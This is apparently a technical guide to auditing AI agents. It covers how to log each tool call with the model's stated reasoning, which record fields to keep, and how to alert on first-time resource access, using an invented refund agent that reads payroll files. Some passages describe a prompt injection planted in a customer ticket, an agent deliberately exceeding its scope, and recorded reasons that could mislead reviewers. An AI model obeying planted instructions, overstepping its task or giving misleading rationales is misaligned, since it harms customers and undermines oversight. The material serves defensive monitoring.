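# Logging AI agents' tool calls with their reasoning, and alerting on first-time resource access

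## Agents, tool calls and the purpose of an audit trail

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again until the task ends. The actions are tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function with given arguments, such as one that queries a database or sends an email. A resource is anything a tool call can read or change, such as a file, table, storage bucket, web host, account or credential.

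An organisation that lets an agent work on its systems needs to be able to establish later what the agent did, under whose authority and with what effect. The usual means is an audit trail, a protected, time-ordered record that someone else can examine. Unlike the logs of ordinary software, an agent's trail can also contain the reasons the model wrote down just before it acted. The organisation can log every tool call together with these reasons. It can also alert a reviewer when an agent touches a resource for the first time, so that the reviewer knows which of many calls to look at.

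The running example is an invented online shop that uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads customers' tickets, looks up orders and invoices, and issues refunds, making about 2,000 resource accesses a day. One day it reads a storage bucket of payroll exports for the first time. The reason it gives is that it is looking for a missing invoice.

### One step of the loop

The code around the model is the harness. It assembles the model's input, executes the tool calls and returns the results. The model only ever produces text; in the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, it "never runs anything on its own". Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same arrangement for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where the input is literally a list of items that grows with each step. For the refund agent, the step that matters goes like this:

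1. The harness builds the input. It contains the agent's standing instructions, the definitions of the available tools, the customer's ticket, and the calls and results so far.
2. The model generates its output. First comes some reasoning, then a tool call: run the function that reads from storage, with the payroll bucket and a file name as arguments. The call carries an identifier.
3. The harness picks out the call, perhaps checks it against rules or asks a person to approve it, and runs the function with the agent's credentials. The storage service receives an ordinary request and returns the file.
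4. The harness appends the result to the input under the same identifier and sends the longer list back to the model.

The loop stops when the model produces a message without a tool call. Bolin notes that an agent can make hundreds of calls before that point. A customer who sees only one line about a refund has therefore seen very little of what the agent did.

The reasoning in the second step, such as the refund agent's remark about a missing invoice, can reach the harness in several forms. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it generates before it answers or calls a tool. Some providers withhold the full text and supply a reasoning summary instead. In Codex, the reasoning item contains a readable summary and an encrypted block for OpenAI's own servers to decrypt. A developer can also require a stated rationale, which is a short reason that the model writes as part of the call.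 Here, "recorded reasoning" means any of these texts, stored with the call it preceded.

### Where the evidence arises

The model's output records what the model requested and the reasons it wrote down. It doesn't show whether the request was carried out, because the harness may have blocked the call or the storage service may have refused it.

The harness handles more of the relevant information than any other component, including the ticket, the reasoning, the call, any approval and the result, so it is the natural place to join them into one record. However, it can't directly record the execution of tools that run elsewhere. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and a single request can trigger several searches there before a response comes back. The response lists what ran, but the customer's harness has to rely on the provider for that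 list.

The third source of evidence is the log of the system that received the call. If the payroll bucket is in Amazon's cloud storage, that log is CloudTrail, which records requests to Amazon's services. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2*, an entry includes the account or role that made the request, the operation, the bucket and file, the network address the request came from and any error code. Amazon produces this log independently of the shop's harness, so a bug in the harness cannot leave the read out. But the log does not include the agent's reason, and if several agents share one role, the role does not show which one made the request.

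The entry may also not exist. Reading a file counts as a "data event", and AWS's *Logging data events* warns that CloudTrail does not log data events by default. The shop has to switch this on before the payroll read, since it cannot get the entry afterwards. Cost is a weak excuse at this scale. AWS charges $0.10 per 100,000 data events, and if each of the refund agent's accesses produced one event, a month of them would cost about six cents, before storage. (Other traffic to the same buckets could cost far more, unless the shop filters what it logs.)

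*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026), a logging framework for agents, similarly separates "cognitive" records of the model's prompts and reasoning, "operational" records of the agent code's own function calls, and "contextual" records of its dealings with outside systems. These categories match closely but not exactly, because AgentTrace gets its contextual records by modifying the software libraries through which the agent's code reaches databases and websites. Those records therefore come from the agent's side of the connection and cannot replace the bucket's own log as an independent check.

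### The questions an audit trail must answer

The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, gives more than one definition of *audit trail*. One is a record of who accessed a system and what operations they performed. A stricter one is a chronological record "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination of the sequence of events" around an operation. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) try to define what "sufficient" requires for agents. They arrive at five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted.

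For the payroll read, an entry that said only "read from storage" would be too vague, because the reviewer needs to know which file the agent read and, ideally, what data came back. Context means the steps around the action. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. A record of only the final email would not show that the first attempt was stopped. It also matters whether the refund agent went straight to the payroll bucket or was first refused access to four others.

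Checking a rule against a record can give three results: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the record is not enough to tell. For example, the shop's rule might be that the refund agent may open finance files only after a person approves. If the harness does not record approvals, no number of other log entries will show whether the payroll read broke the rule. Nian and colleagues state this as a formal proposition, which they rightly call shallow but consequential. Someone therefore has to think of the rules before choosing what to log.

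Responsibility usually runs along a chain from the user through the agent and its tools to the service. The bucket's log covers only the last link. The earlier links include the customer who wrote the ticket, the team that deployed the agent and the engineer who gave its role access to payroll files. The last question is whether anyone could have altered the record, and the answers to the other four depend on it.

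These five questions come from an argument about what a sound verdict must contain. The authors acknowledge that they do not report a complete audit of a deployed system, and they limit compliance to rules that a machine can check. The list does not include "Why did the agent do it?" The shop can establish that the read broke a rule without knowing the reason, though the reason matters for what the shop does next.

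### Chat histories and debugging traces

Most teams that run agents already keep some record, usually a chat history or a debugging trace, which is easy to mistake for an audit trail.

A chat history exists so that the model can continue the conversation. Models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so harnesses shorten the history when it grows too long. Bolin explains that Codex does this automatically past a set length, replacing the earlier input with a smaller list of items that includes an encrypted item the customer cannot read. The agent can keep working after this, but a reviewer who has only the shortened history may find the payroll call missing.

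A debugging trace is a set of timed entries, called "spans", for the operations involved in handling one request. Engineers use traces to find slow or failing parts, and a sample is enough for that. Elastic's *How we fixed head-based sampling in OpenTelemetry* says that most production systems sample their traces because sending every span is expensive. In head-based sampling, the system decides at the start of a request whether to keep its trace. If the shop kept one trace in ten at random, the payroll read would have a nine in ten chance of being lost. Alerts on first-time access would also be unreliable, since the first read in the sample could be the agent's tenth. Tail-based sampling, which decides after the spans have been collected, could keep the unusual requests if someone has defined "unusual" beforehand.

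Debugging tools also handle logging failures differently from audit trails. AlSayyad and colleagues designed AgentTrace so that the agent always keeps running when logging fails. That is sensible for users who do not want a full disk to halt refunds. In an audit trail, it means an agent can act without leaving a record, so an operator might prefer to have the agent wait.

A log's file format does not determine whether it is an audit trail. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in cloud systems, has its audit trail in a general monitoring service, with the same kind of trace identifiers that debugging tools use. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* lists nine types of event, including every tool call with its input and output and every human approval or rejection. These cover a good part of the five questions. The page also says that customers can see "why" the agent acted, but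 this is less convincing, because none of the fields it documents for a call to the model contains a reason. They record details such as the model's name, the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) and the conversation thread.

### Why the call leaves the reason open

Even if the shop has a perfect record of the payroll read itself, with the role, file, time and result, at least three quite different explanations for the read would fit that record.

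The read may be a mistake. For example, an order has no invoice attached, so the agent searches storage for files with "export" in their names and opens the wrong one. The shop should then narrow the agent's permissions or improve the search tool, and it probably doesn't need to do anything more.

Or a customer's ticket may contain a planted instruction telling the agent to fetch the salary file and paste it into the reply. This is a prompt injection, an attack that places commands in material the model will read. As AdminDroid points out in a blog post on risky agents, such an attack gets the agent to misuse the permissions it has, without giving it new ones. The shop now has an attacker, and it urgently needs to know where the file went and which other tickets contain the same text.

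It could also be a deliberate breach of scope, in which the model identifies the payroll files in its reasoning as outside its task but opens them anyway because they might help close the ticket. Narrower permissions would stop this particular read but not the model's tendency to exceed its scope, which may show up wherever the shop uses the same model.

The permission system does not distinguish these cases, because it allowed the read in all of them. Nian and colleagues, citing work by Shawn Li and Yue Zhao, say the harm agents do lies in the gap between the authority an action uses and the authority the user granted. The agent's role allowed it to open payroll files, but neither the person who asked for a refund nor whoever set the agent up to handle refunds meant it to.

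The material around the call can separate the three cases. The ticket is part of the model's input, so a reviewer can find an instruction planted there if the harness kept the input. The recorded reasoning may show a search going wrong, or show that the model had noted the limits of its task. It may also mislead, since "Looking for a missing invoice" fits an honest mistake very well, but a model could write the same words in the other two cases. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean the degree to which recorded reasoning reflects what determined the action, and "monitorability" to mean how well an observer can predict a model's relevant behaviour from its reasoning and actions together. How much of either to expect is an empirical question.

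### Why first-time access is a natural trigger

Someone has to choose which calls to review this way. At 30 seconds each, a reviewer would need nearly 17 hours to get through the refund agent's 2,000 daily accesses, and the shop may run other agents.

The monitoring system keeps a baseline of the resources already seen for an agent or group of agents within a chosen period, and raises a first-time access alert when an access touches a resource outside it. This filter is attractive because nobody has to specify in advance what misuse looks like, and the test does not depend on anything the model wrote about itself. It especially suits agents with narrow jobs. The refund agent uses the same order tables and invoice folders all day, so access to a new resource should be rare, and all three stories about the payroll read involve such an access.

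Commercial products already work this way. Microsoft's documentation for Entra ID Protection, a service that watches for compromised accounts, describes building a baseline of each agent's normal activity and flagging "unfamiliar resource access". It says only that the detection can mean an attacker is after sensitive resources beyond the agent's purpose. The detection can also have a harmless cause, such as the shop moving its invoices to a new bucket.

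The filter also misses misuse of resources the agent routinely accesses. An agent that leaks customer addresses from a table it reads every day sets off no alert. In the simplest design, the first read of the payroll bucket adds it to the baseline, so unless someone acts on that one alert, the agent can read the bucket again the next day without raising another.

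## What to record for each tool call

The table below shows a complete record that the shop's harness might write for the refund agent's read of the payroll bucket. The values are invented.

| Group | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Acting for | customer C-20931 |
| | Agent | refund-agent 3.2, configuration 41 |
| | Model | example-model-2026-08 |
| | Parent agent | none |
| | Responsible team | customer service |
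| Task | Ticket, session, step | T-5518, S-7734, step 12 |
| Call | Tool | read_storage 1.4 |
| | Arguments | bucket: shop-payroll-exports; file: 2026-08/export-0831.csv |
| | Reasoning | stated rationale: "Looking for a missing invoice" |
| Resource | Normalised name | storage/shop-payroll-exports/2026-08/export-0831.csv |
| | Data class | payroll |
| Authority | Credential | role refund-agent-prod |
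| | Policy decision | allowed by rule storage-read, version 7 |
| | Approval | none requested |
| Result | Outcome | success, 310 rows, 48,212 bytes |
| | Full result | item 9f2c in the restricted store, with its hash |
| | Side effects | no change in storage; file text added to the model's input |
| | Service's request number | 7KD2-551 |
| Times | Requested, allowed, started, finished | 14 September 2026, 10:42:07.310, .318, .320 and .655 UTC |
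| Links | Source of the file name | step 11, a storage search |
| | Retry of | none, first attempt |
| | In the model's input | ticket T-5518, steps 1 to 11 |

This is a lot to record for one file read, but the harness can collect most of it without extra work, and each field helps with at least one of the five questions an auditor has to answer.

### The five dimensions of auditability

Nian and colleagues turn those questions into five properties of a system's records, which they call dimensions. They start from the verdict that an auditor should be able to reach about an action, and write it as

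$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

Here $s$ is the action, $c$ is the context in which it happened, $\nu$ is either "comply" or "violate", $r$ is the component or chain of components responsible, and $\sigma$ is the protection the record had against alteration. Each dimension supplies one of these terms:

- Action recoverability ($s$) means that an auditor can reconstruct what the agent did. The tool, arguments, resource and result fields serve this purpose.
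- Lifecycle coverage ($c$) means that the record includes the phases around the action, such as refusals, retries and approvals. It depends on the task, time and link fields.
- Policy checkability ($\nu$) means that a program can decide from the record whether the action broke a rule. The necessary fields vary with the rule.
- Responsibility attribution ($r$) means that an auditor can follow the chain from the component that acted back to whoever started the task, using the identity and authority fields.
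- Evidence integrity ($\sigma$) concerns the protection of the whole record, for example with signatures, so no field in the table provides it alone.

Policy checkability depends on action recoverability and lifecycle coverage, because nobody can check a rule against an action or an approval that the record leaves out. Nian and colleagues argue that other candidates either fall under one of the five, as timeliness does under policy checkability, or are design constraints, such as privacy. They concede that they have no formal proof that the list is complete.

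### Choosing the fields

An investigator needs a tool call's arguments to identify the payroll read, because the same function opens invoices and payroll files. Nian and colleagues would say that a log without the arguments covers the action but does not let anyone recover it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an audit of three agent frameworks. All three controlled which tools an agent could use, but none checked argument values by default. With such a framework, the log may be the first place anyone could notice the file name.

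Arguments alone don't identify the resource, because a storage path, a web link and a shortcut can all lead to the same file. If the shop compared raw arguments, it would count these as three resources and raise two false first-time alerts. Someone searching for every read of the file would also miss some. The harness should therefore translate each argument into one agreed name, and keep the original in case the translation was wrong. A database query may draw on several tables, so the resource field has to accept a list, and a saved view's name may give no hint that it draws on the payroll table. The harness may not be able to work out in advance which resources a shell command will use, and the shop then has to rely on the logs of the systems the command touched.

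An outcome of "success" means only that the service reported no error. Shah and Kathrotia describe a benchmark called ToolMaze, in which agents' recovery dropped most when a tool returned plausible but corrupted data without an error code. An investigator therefore needs access to the returned data. The main side effect of a read is that the file's text enters the model's input, and the agent can copy it into any later message. If the service provides a request number, recording it lets the investigator match the record to the right entry in the bucket's own log, even if several agents share a role.

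The identity fields should make each tool call traceable to a person. The refund agent uses one credential for all its customers, so the log must record the customer's account separately. Tracing a call takes more steps when several agents work together. In one of Nian and colleagues' examples, agent A hands a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to fetch sensitive data from an outside service. If the log contains only B's request, an auditor cannot see that A started the task.

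Each record should name the model that produced the response rather than the model requested, because a provider may answer a request for a general name with a particular version. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for monitoring data, has separate fields for the two. The record should also identify the version of the agent's instructions and tools in force, since these change over time. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft logging format submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, recommends opening each session with a fingerprint of the agent's configuration and a list of its enabled tools. These details could help an investigator notice that the refund agent began to read new buckets on the day someone edited its instructions.

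To show the authority for a call, the record needs the credential, the rule that allowed or refused the call, and any approval. Each approval should have its own number and list the approver, the time, what it covers and how many times the agent has used it. The count matters because, according to work that Shah and Kathrotia cite, an agent that retries or resumes after a crash can use one approval several times if the system issues a new single-use token on each attempt. For example, the agent could issue three £40 refunds when a manager approved only one.

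Links to earlier steps help explain where a call came from. In the example, the file name came from a storage search at step 11. Ordinary traces list what each step did, but Nian and colleagues point out that readers must infer what each step relied on. The harness can list everything in the model's input because it assembled that input, but it can't identify which item led to the call. If the ticket contained a planted instruction, the list would include both the ticket and the harmless search result.

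### Refusals, retries, fallbacks and handoffs

A harness that records only the tool calls that return a result will miss some of the most useful evidence. If the refund agent tried four other buckets and the storage service refused each time, the log should contain a full record of each attempt. Sharif's draft lists five outcomes: success, failure, timeout, denied and escalated. Escalated means that the harness passed the decision to a person or a higher-authority agent. Records of denied calls can also include a reason code, such as missing permission or revoked identity. These distinctions are useful because four refusals for missing permission suggest that an agent is probing, whereas four timeouts suggest a slow network.

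After a timeout, the harness has stopped waiting but the service may have finished the job, so an agent that repeats a timed-out refund may pay the customer twice. Each retry should therefore have its own record that points to the first attempt and includes the retry's arguments, so that a reader can see whether the agent repeated the call or changed it. A fallback, in which the harness switches to another tool or model after a failure, should have the same kind of record. A replacement model may behave differently, and an investigator who doesn't know about the switch will attribute its actions to the original model.

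When one agent hands work to another, the record should contain the task, the permissions that went with it and the number of the new session. Shah and Kathrotia add a check that the second agent does not receive more permissions than the first had.

They also want the harness to log each time it shortens the conversation history. They cite a set of tests called ConPACT, in which the shortening methods kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints. If the refund agent's task began with an instruction to stay out of finance files and the harness dropped it at step 9, the model would no longer have that instruction in its context at step 12. An investigator needs the text from before and after the cut to discover this.

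An empty field is ambiguous in all of these cases. Nian and colleagues note that their coverage measure cannot distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that the logger missed, and they suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. The example record likewise gives the approval as "none requested" and the parent agent as "none". These values are useful only if the harness checks before it writes them. A "none requested" filled in by default when the software has no information is worse than a blank, because readers will take it to mean that no approval was requested.

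### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Suppose the shop has a written rule that the refund agent may read payroll data only after a person approves. The storage permissions don't enforce this rule, so the read went through. To tell if the agent followed the rule, an auditor needs to know whether the file contained payroll data and whether a person approved access to that file before the read.

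Nian and colleagues' proposition about missing fields covers this case. Let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields required to decide a rule $\pi$, and let $S_\pi$ be the steps whose records could help to decide it, here the read and any approval step. For each step $s_i$, let $\widehat{F}(s_i; \mathcal{L})$ be the fields that an auditor can recover about it from the audit record $\mathcal{L}$. If there is at least one such step, then

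$$\exists f \in F_\pi:\ f \notin \widehat{F}(s_i; \mathcal{L})\ \text{for all}\ s_i \in S_\pi \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi(\mathcal{L}) = \bot$$

where $\bot$ means "undecidable from the record". The proof takes one step. By definition, deciding the rule requires every field in $F_\pi$ to turn up somewhere among the relevant steps, and $f$ turns up nowhere. The difficult part in practice is working out which fields belong in $F_\pi$.

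Applied to the payroll read, this gives the following results:

| What the log contains about approval | Result |
|---|---|
| An approval for this file, four minutes before the read | complied |
| "None requested" | violated |
| An approval for this file, with no time | undecidable |
| No approval field | undecidable |

The example record falls in the second row, so the shop can establish that the agent broke the rule. Without an approval field, all payroll reads by agents on that harness would fall in the last row, including those a manager had approved. The gap would also affect other rules that mention approval, such as one on refunds above £200 or one on deleting customer accounts. This is how one omitted field can make a whole class of policies uncheckable, as Nian and colleagues say.

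The approval can be logged as a separate event, provided that something connects it to the file and the agent, because the formula covers all the relevant steps. The shop may also find evidence outside the log by asking the finance manager or searching her email, but it would then be relying on her memory and whatever she happened to keep. Adding the field now would not help with last month's reads.

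Before deployment, the shop can write down each rule, list the fields needed to check it, and try to tell from one sample record whether the rule was followed. A rule such as "Do not reveal anything that could identify the customer" depends on the meaning of a text, and Nian and colleagues leave rules of this kind as an open problem. A person will have to check those rules by reading the arguments and results, so the shop must keep both.

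### What existing formats capture

Four existing formats differ considerably in what they would record about the payroll read. The OpenTelemetry column covers the entry for a call to the model.

| | AgentTrace | OpenTelemetry | Sharif's draft | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | summary | in the message text, if switched on | hash | full |
| Result | summary | in the message text, if switched on | hash, optional size | full |
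| Resource | address or query, no agreed name | no separate field | no field | within the arguments |
| Approval | no field | no field | escalation and override records | separate event |
| Model | with the reasoning | requested and actual | optional | separate event |

A wrapper around the agent's code writes AgentTrace's operational entries, one when a function starts and another when it finishes or fails. AlSayyad and colleagues store only summaries of the arguments and results in these entries, which keeps the log small. The contextual entries, which record interactions with outside systems, contain more detail about the resource, including web addresses and the structure of database queries. An investigator could probably identify the payroll file from the contextual entries but would find no record of approval in them.

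OpenTelemetry's conventions matter most for compatibility because many monitoring tools accept its format. For each model call, they require the operation type and provider, and recommend token counts and the reason the model stopped. The conversation text, which includes tool calls with their arguments and results, is opt-in and, according to the documentation, probably contains sensitive information. A team that keeps the default settings may therefore have token counts for each step but no copy of the tool calls and arguments the model produced.

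The conventions also have a separate operation for executing a tool, and they are still changing. According to Greptime (2026), a software vendor, version 1.38 added tool definitions and call details, and version 1.39 added the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. In May 2026 both sets of conventions were still marked as in development. OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved* now directs readers to a separate repository for the current text. A team that adopts the conventions should note which version its software uses, or its older records may become hard to search.

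Sharif's draft has the most careful treatment of authority. The record of an action can point to an earlier record that authorised it, and a refusal must be recorded before the action could have run. Sharif submitted the draft as an individual, so it is a proposal and not an IETF standard. Its main weakness for the refund agent is that the required fields for a tool call include the tool's name and a hash of its arguments, but not the resource or the user on whose behalf the agent acts. A shop that kept only those fields could not raise a first-time alert on the payroll bucket. It could add a resource field, since software following the draft is meant to preserve unknown fields in that part of the record. In the draft's worked example, a record marked as written before a call mistakenly includes the call's duration, 145 milliseconds. Separate start and finish entries, which Azure SRE Agent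 has, avoid this problem.

Azure SRE Agent would preserve the most about the read itself. According to Microsoft's documentation, it logs each tool call's full input and output, the agent that made the call, and a number that pairs the call's start with its end. It logs handoffs between agents as a separate event. The documentation covers authorization in less detail. It lists no credential field for tool calls, and for approval decisions it gives a sample query but no list of fields, so a customer would have to inspect real entries to find out whether an approval can be matched to a particular call.

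Kekatos and colleagues, cited by Shah and Kathrotia, found that the existing agent logs they studied rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. They replayed the logs through a program that checks rules about the order of events, but without this information the program could often only flag risky kinds of action. It caught most of the attack sequences but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

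Shah and Kathrotia ran a comparison of their own with 240 simulated runs. Half were harmless, and the other half each contained one of six kinds of fault, such as a planted instruction, a constraint lost during shortening or an approval reused after the harness had restored an earlier state. They tried to detect the faults, and locate the step that caused each, from three kinds of log:

| Log | Faults detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step located |
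|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style entries | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Shah and Kathrotia's full records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Shah and Kathrotia's full records cover tool calls and every other point at which the harness moves information, such as into the model's input, into long-term memory or to another agent. The 98.3% is limited evidence of how well this would work in real incidents, because they wrote the logging software and chose faults that occur at the points where it writes records. Real faults will not always occur at those points, and Shah and Kathrotia say their approach still needs broader testing on live systems.

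A log of tool calls alone revealed only 20 of the 120 faults, even under controlled conditions, because many of the faults happened between calls. When the researchers removed the fields that describe and connect inputs and outputs from their full records, the share of faulty steps they could locate fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. Removing approvals and the identifiers of saved states instead reduced it to 65.0%. If that pattern holds elsewhere, most log formats should record the links between steps more thoroughly.

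### Full arguments, summaries or hashes

The example record points to a complete copy of a payroll file, so anyone who can open the audit store can also read salaries. Arguments can be sensitive too. For example, AgentTrace logs the headers of web requests, which often contain access tokens that would let a reader of the log act as the agent. Storing less reduces these risks, but each way of doing so removes something an investigator may need.

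Sharif's draft requires hashes for arguments and results and forbids raw inputs and outputs in the audit record. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, but the data can't practically be recovered from it. An operator who wants the raw data has to keep it in a separate system and link it by record number.

An investigator can recover more from a hash when the original is easy to guess. The arguments of the payroll read are a bucket and a file name, so if the shop has 50,000 stored files, she can compute the hash for every one and look for a match. This would take roughly six seconds, going by Sharif's estimates, which come to about 0.11 milliseconds to prepare and hash each record. An outsider with the list of files could do the same, so a plain hash hides very little here. For identifiers, Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes,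 which only someone with a secret key can compute.

If the agent then sent a customer an email containing salaries, and the log held only a hash of the email, the investigator could not recover the text, even by guessing. She could use the hash only to check whether a copy supplied by the customer was genuine.

Redaction keeps more information. The shop could mask the names and amounts in the payroll file but keep the column headings and row count. An investigator would then know that the agent had received salary data on 310 people, which is enough to judge how serious the incident is, but wouldn't know whom to notify. Automatic redaction can also remove the key piece of evidence. A filter that masks email addresses to protect customers would also mask the address a hijacked agent sent the file to. Summaries have a similar weakness, because whoever designs them has to decide what is important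 before anything has gone wrong.

The example record avoids most of these losses. The main record contains the tool, resource name, approval and outcome in plain text, so that alerts and searches work. Long or sensitive content goes into a store that few people can open, and the main record keeps a pointer to it and a hash that reveals any change. Shah and Kathrotia recommend the same division, and put full tool arguments in the restricted store. For the refund agent, file and bucket names are better left in the main record unless they contain personal details. If they do, a keyed hash can replace them. First-time alerts will still work, because they only check whether the same value has appeared before, but the reviewer will need a way to look up the real name.

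The shop may not need a second copy of a file that the agent only read. If the storage service keeps old versions, the version number and a hash are enough for as long as the original survives. They are not enough for messages the agent sent or text it received from outside, because the harness may have the only copy the shop controls.

Full results can be large enough to justify logging them selectively, but the other fields are small enough to record them all. Sharif estimates that a record with optional fields takes 800 to 2,000 bytes. At two records for each of its 2,000 daily accesses, the refund agent would produce at most 8 megabytes a day, or about 3 gigabytes a year. Logging also adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a tool some of them built, checks each call against policy and logs its full arguments, output and decision with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds,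 while a model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond.

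## Capturing the reasoning and linking it to the call

In the example record, the reason for the payroll read is five words that the model wrote as part of the call. The shop could also have kept the model's full chain of thought or a summary of it, or asked for an explanation afterwards.

| Source | When it arises | Who can obtain it | Cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain of thought | before the call | whoever runs the model | the reasoning tokens and their storage | influences that the model did not write down |
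| Reasoning summary | before the call | customers of a hosted model, if they switch it on | the reasoning tokens, which the provider bills in any case | whatever the summariser drops |
| Stated rationale | as the model writes the call | anyone who defines the tool | a few dozen output tokens per call | most alternatives, doubts and intermediate steps |
| Later explanation | minutes to months after the call | anyone who can still query the model | another model call, with the old conversation as input | anything the model no longer has in its input |

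Suppose the refund agent's full chain of thought included the sentence "This export is in a payroll bucket, so it may be salaries, but it might list the order too." The provider's summary could be "Checking the August export for the invoice." A reviewer who saw only the summary would not learn that the model had identified the bucket as payroll, the kind of detail that distinguishes a deliberate breach of scope from an innocent mistake. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* says that a separate model writes the summaries and that they preserve the key ideas, but a summary written for general use may still omit a remark that only a security reviewer would care about.

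An explanation written after the action is the weakest of the four. tianpan.co's *Your Agent's Audit Log Records Everything Except the Reason*, a blog post for engineers, describes a support agent that denied a customer a refund three weeks earlier. The log contains every document the agent looked up, but not why those documents led to a refusal. Anyone who works out a reason from the log is making a new inference, which the post calls "a guess with a timestamp". A reason written before the action could at least have influenced it. The post is a practitioner's opinion, not research, but this argument depends only on the order of events.

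### What providers return

The standard interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not return their hosted models' full chain of thought. They offer a readable summary and an encrypted copy that the customer can send back but not read.

| Model | Readable text | Default setting | Encrypted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (hosted) | summary | off | in each reasoning item, if OpenAI does not store the conversation |
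| Claude | summary | off on recent models | with each reasoning block |
| Gemini | summary | off | with function calls and some other output |
| gpt-oss (open-weight) | full text | on | not needed |

Developers can easily miss that reasoning summaries are often off by default. OpenAI and Google supply them only on request, and OpenAI may first require the customer to verify its organisation. Anthropic includes them by default for Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, but not for newer ones. If the shop upgraded from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 and relied on the default, it would still receive reasoning blocks, but their text would be empty. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, a blogger describes opening the session logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and finding a 600-character signature where the reasoning should have been.

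A summary can also be missing when the setting is on. Google's *Gemini thinking* warns that the model may not reason enough on a simple request to produce one. Claude can skip reasoning on such requests. If the developer forces a tool call on a Claude model that allows this, the response starts with the call and contains no reasoning. A reply in the OpenAI forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* acknowledged that o3, an older model, sometimes omitted summaries, particularly when the request included tools. The reply suggested leaving out the tools, but an agent needs them.

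Other users have reported summaries that suddenly stopped arriving. JD42 described this for one of OpenAI's settings in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, and *Missing Gemini thought summaries* describes it for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Although these are individual complaints, they are reason enough for the shop to count its empty reasoning fields each day. OpenAI and Google both report how many reasoning tokens a response used, which helps to interpret the empty fields. If the summary is empty but the model used 640 reasoning tokens, there was reasoning that the shop did not receive, whereas a count of zero means there was nothing to summarise.

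Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, do not have this restriction. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes a convention in which a service running these models returns the raw text in a field called "reasoning" unless the request excludes it. A shop that runs such a model on its own servers can keep all of the reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its reasoning models generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response. At 1,000 tokens per call and about four characters per token, the refund agent would produce 8 megabytes of reasoning a day, about as much as the rest of its log.

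A company that deploys someone else's hosted model can store the reasoning summary, the encrypted copy of the reasoning, the stated rationale and any notes the model writes for the user. Several recent Claude models can write a progress update before a tool call, saying what they have just found and will do next. OpenAI labels similar messages "commentary". These notes are useful, but the model writes them for someone watching the agent work, and Claude writes fewer of them in long chains of calls. The company should label them as notes where it can. When summaries are on, Anthropic returns progress updates and reasoning summaries in the same form, so the harness cannot distinguish them.

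The encrypted copy is worth keeping for one possible use in an investigation, but the shop should not count on it. If the shop sends the copy back with the original conversation, the provider can decrypt it and let the model continue with its earlier reasoning available. The model would then have a better basis for answering questions than the calls and results alone. However, recent Claude models may refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in an answer, and OpenAI removes the old reasoning if the shop has moved to a different model family.

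### A required rationale field

The shop has the most control over the stated rationale, because it writes the tool definitions. In AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, "decision rationale" is one of seven standard fields for an agent's log. One way to obtain it is to make it a required argument. In Anthropic's format, the definition of the storage tool could look like this:

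```json
{
  "name": "read_storage",
  "description": "Read one file from the shop's storage.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "rationale": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Why this file is needed now. Name the ticket or earlier result that led to it, and what you expect the file to contain. One or two sentences."
      },
      "source_step": {
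        "type": "integer",
        "description": "The step whose result contained the file name. Use 0 for the ticket."
      },
      "bucket": { "type": "string" },
      "file": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["rationale", "source_step", "bucket", "file"]
  }
}
```

The harness saves all four arguments and passes only the bucket and file to the storage service, which would not recognise the other two. The rationale comes first so that the model will normally write its reason before the file name, although it may already have chosen the file in its chain of thought. The harness can check the source step automatically. If the model names step 11, the harness can look for the file name in that step's result. This works only if the harness numbers the results it shows to the model.

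A schema can require text in the field, but it cannot require the text to be informative. The following entries would all be valid:

| Rationale | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| "Needed for the task" | nothing, because it fits every call |
| "Looking for a missing invoice" | whether an invoice is missing, but not why the agent chose this file |
| "T-5518 reports no invoice for order 80417, placed 31 August. The search returned an export for that date, which should list the order." | whether the invoice is missing, the order date, the search result, and whether the file lists the order |

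The third entry may still be a poor reason to open a payroll file, but it contains four claims that a reviewer can compare with the rest of the log, and finding a false one would be informative. The shop can look for empty formulas by counting repeated rationales. A sentence that accompanies 400 of the day's 2,000 accesses is probably not useful. The harness could also reject vague entries and ask again, but it should then keep both versions, because the model may have written the second one mainly to get past the filter.

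tianpan.co recommends going further and storing reasons as separate fields, including the factors the agent considered, their weights and its confidence. Fields make searching easier, and a field for the policy the agent applied would be useful for refund decisions. The numbers are less convincing. A model asked for a weight will supply one, but a reviewer has no way to tell what 0.7 means or whether the model used it.

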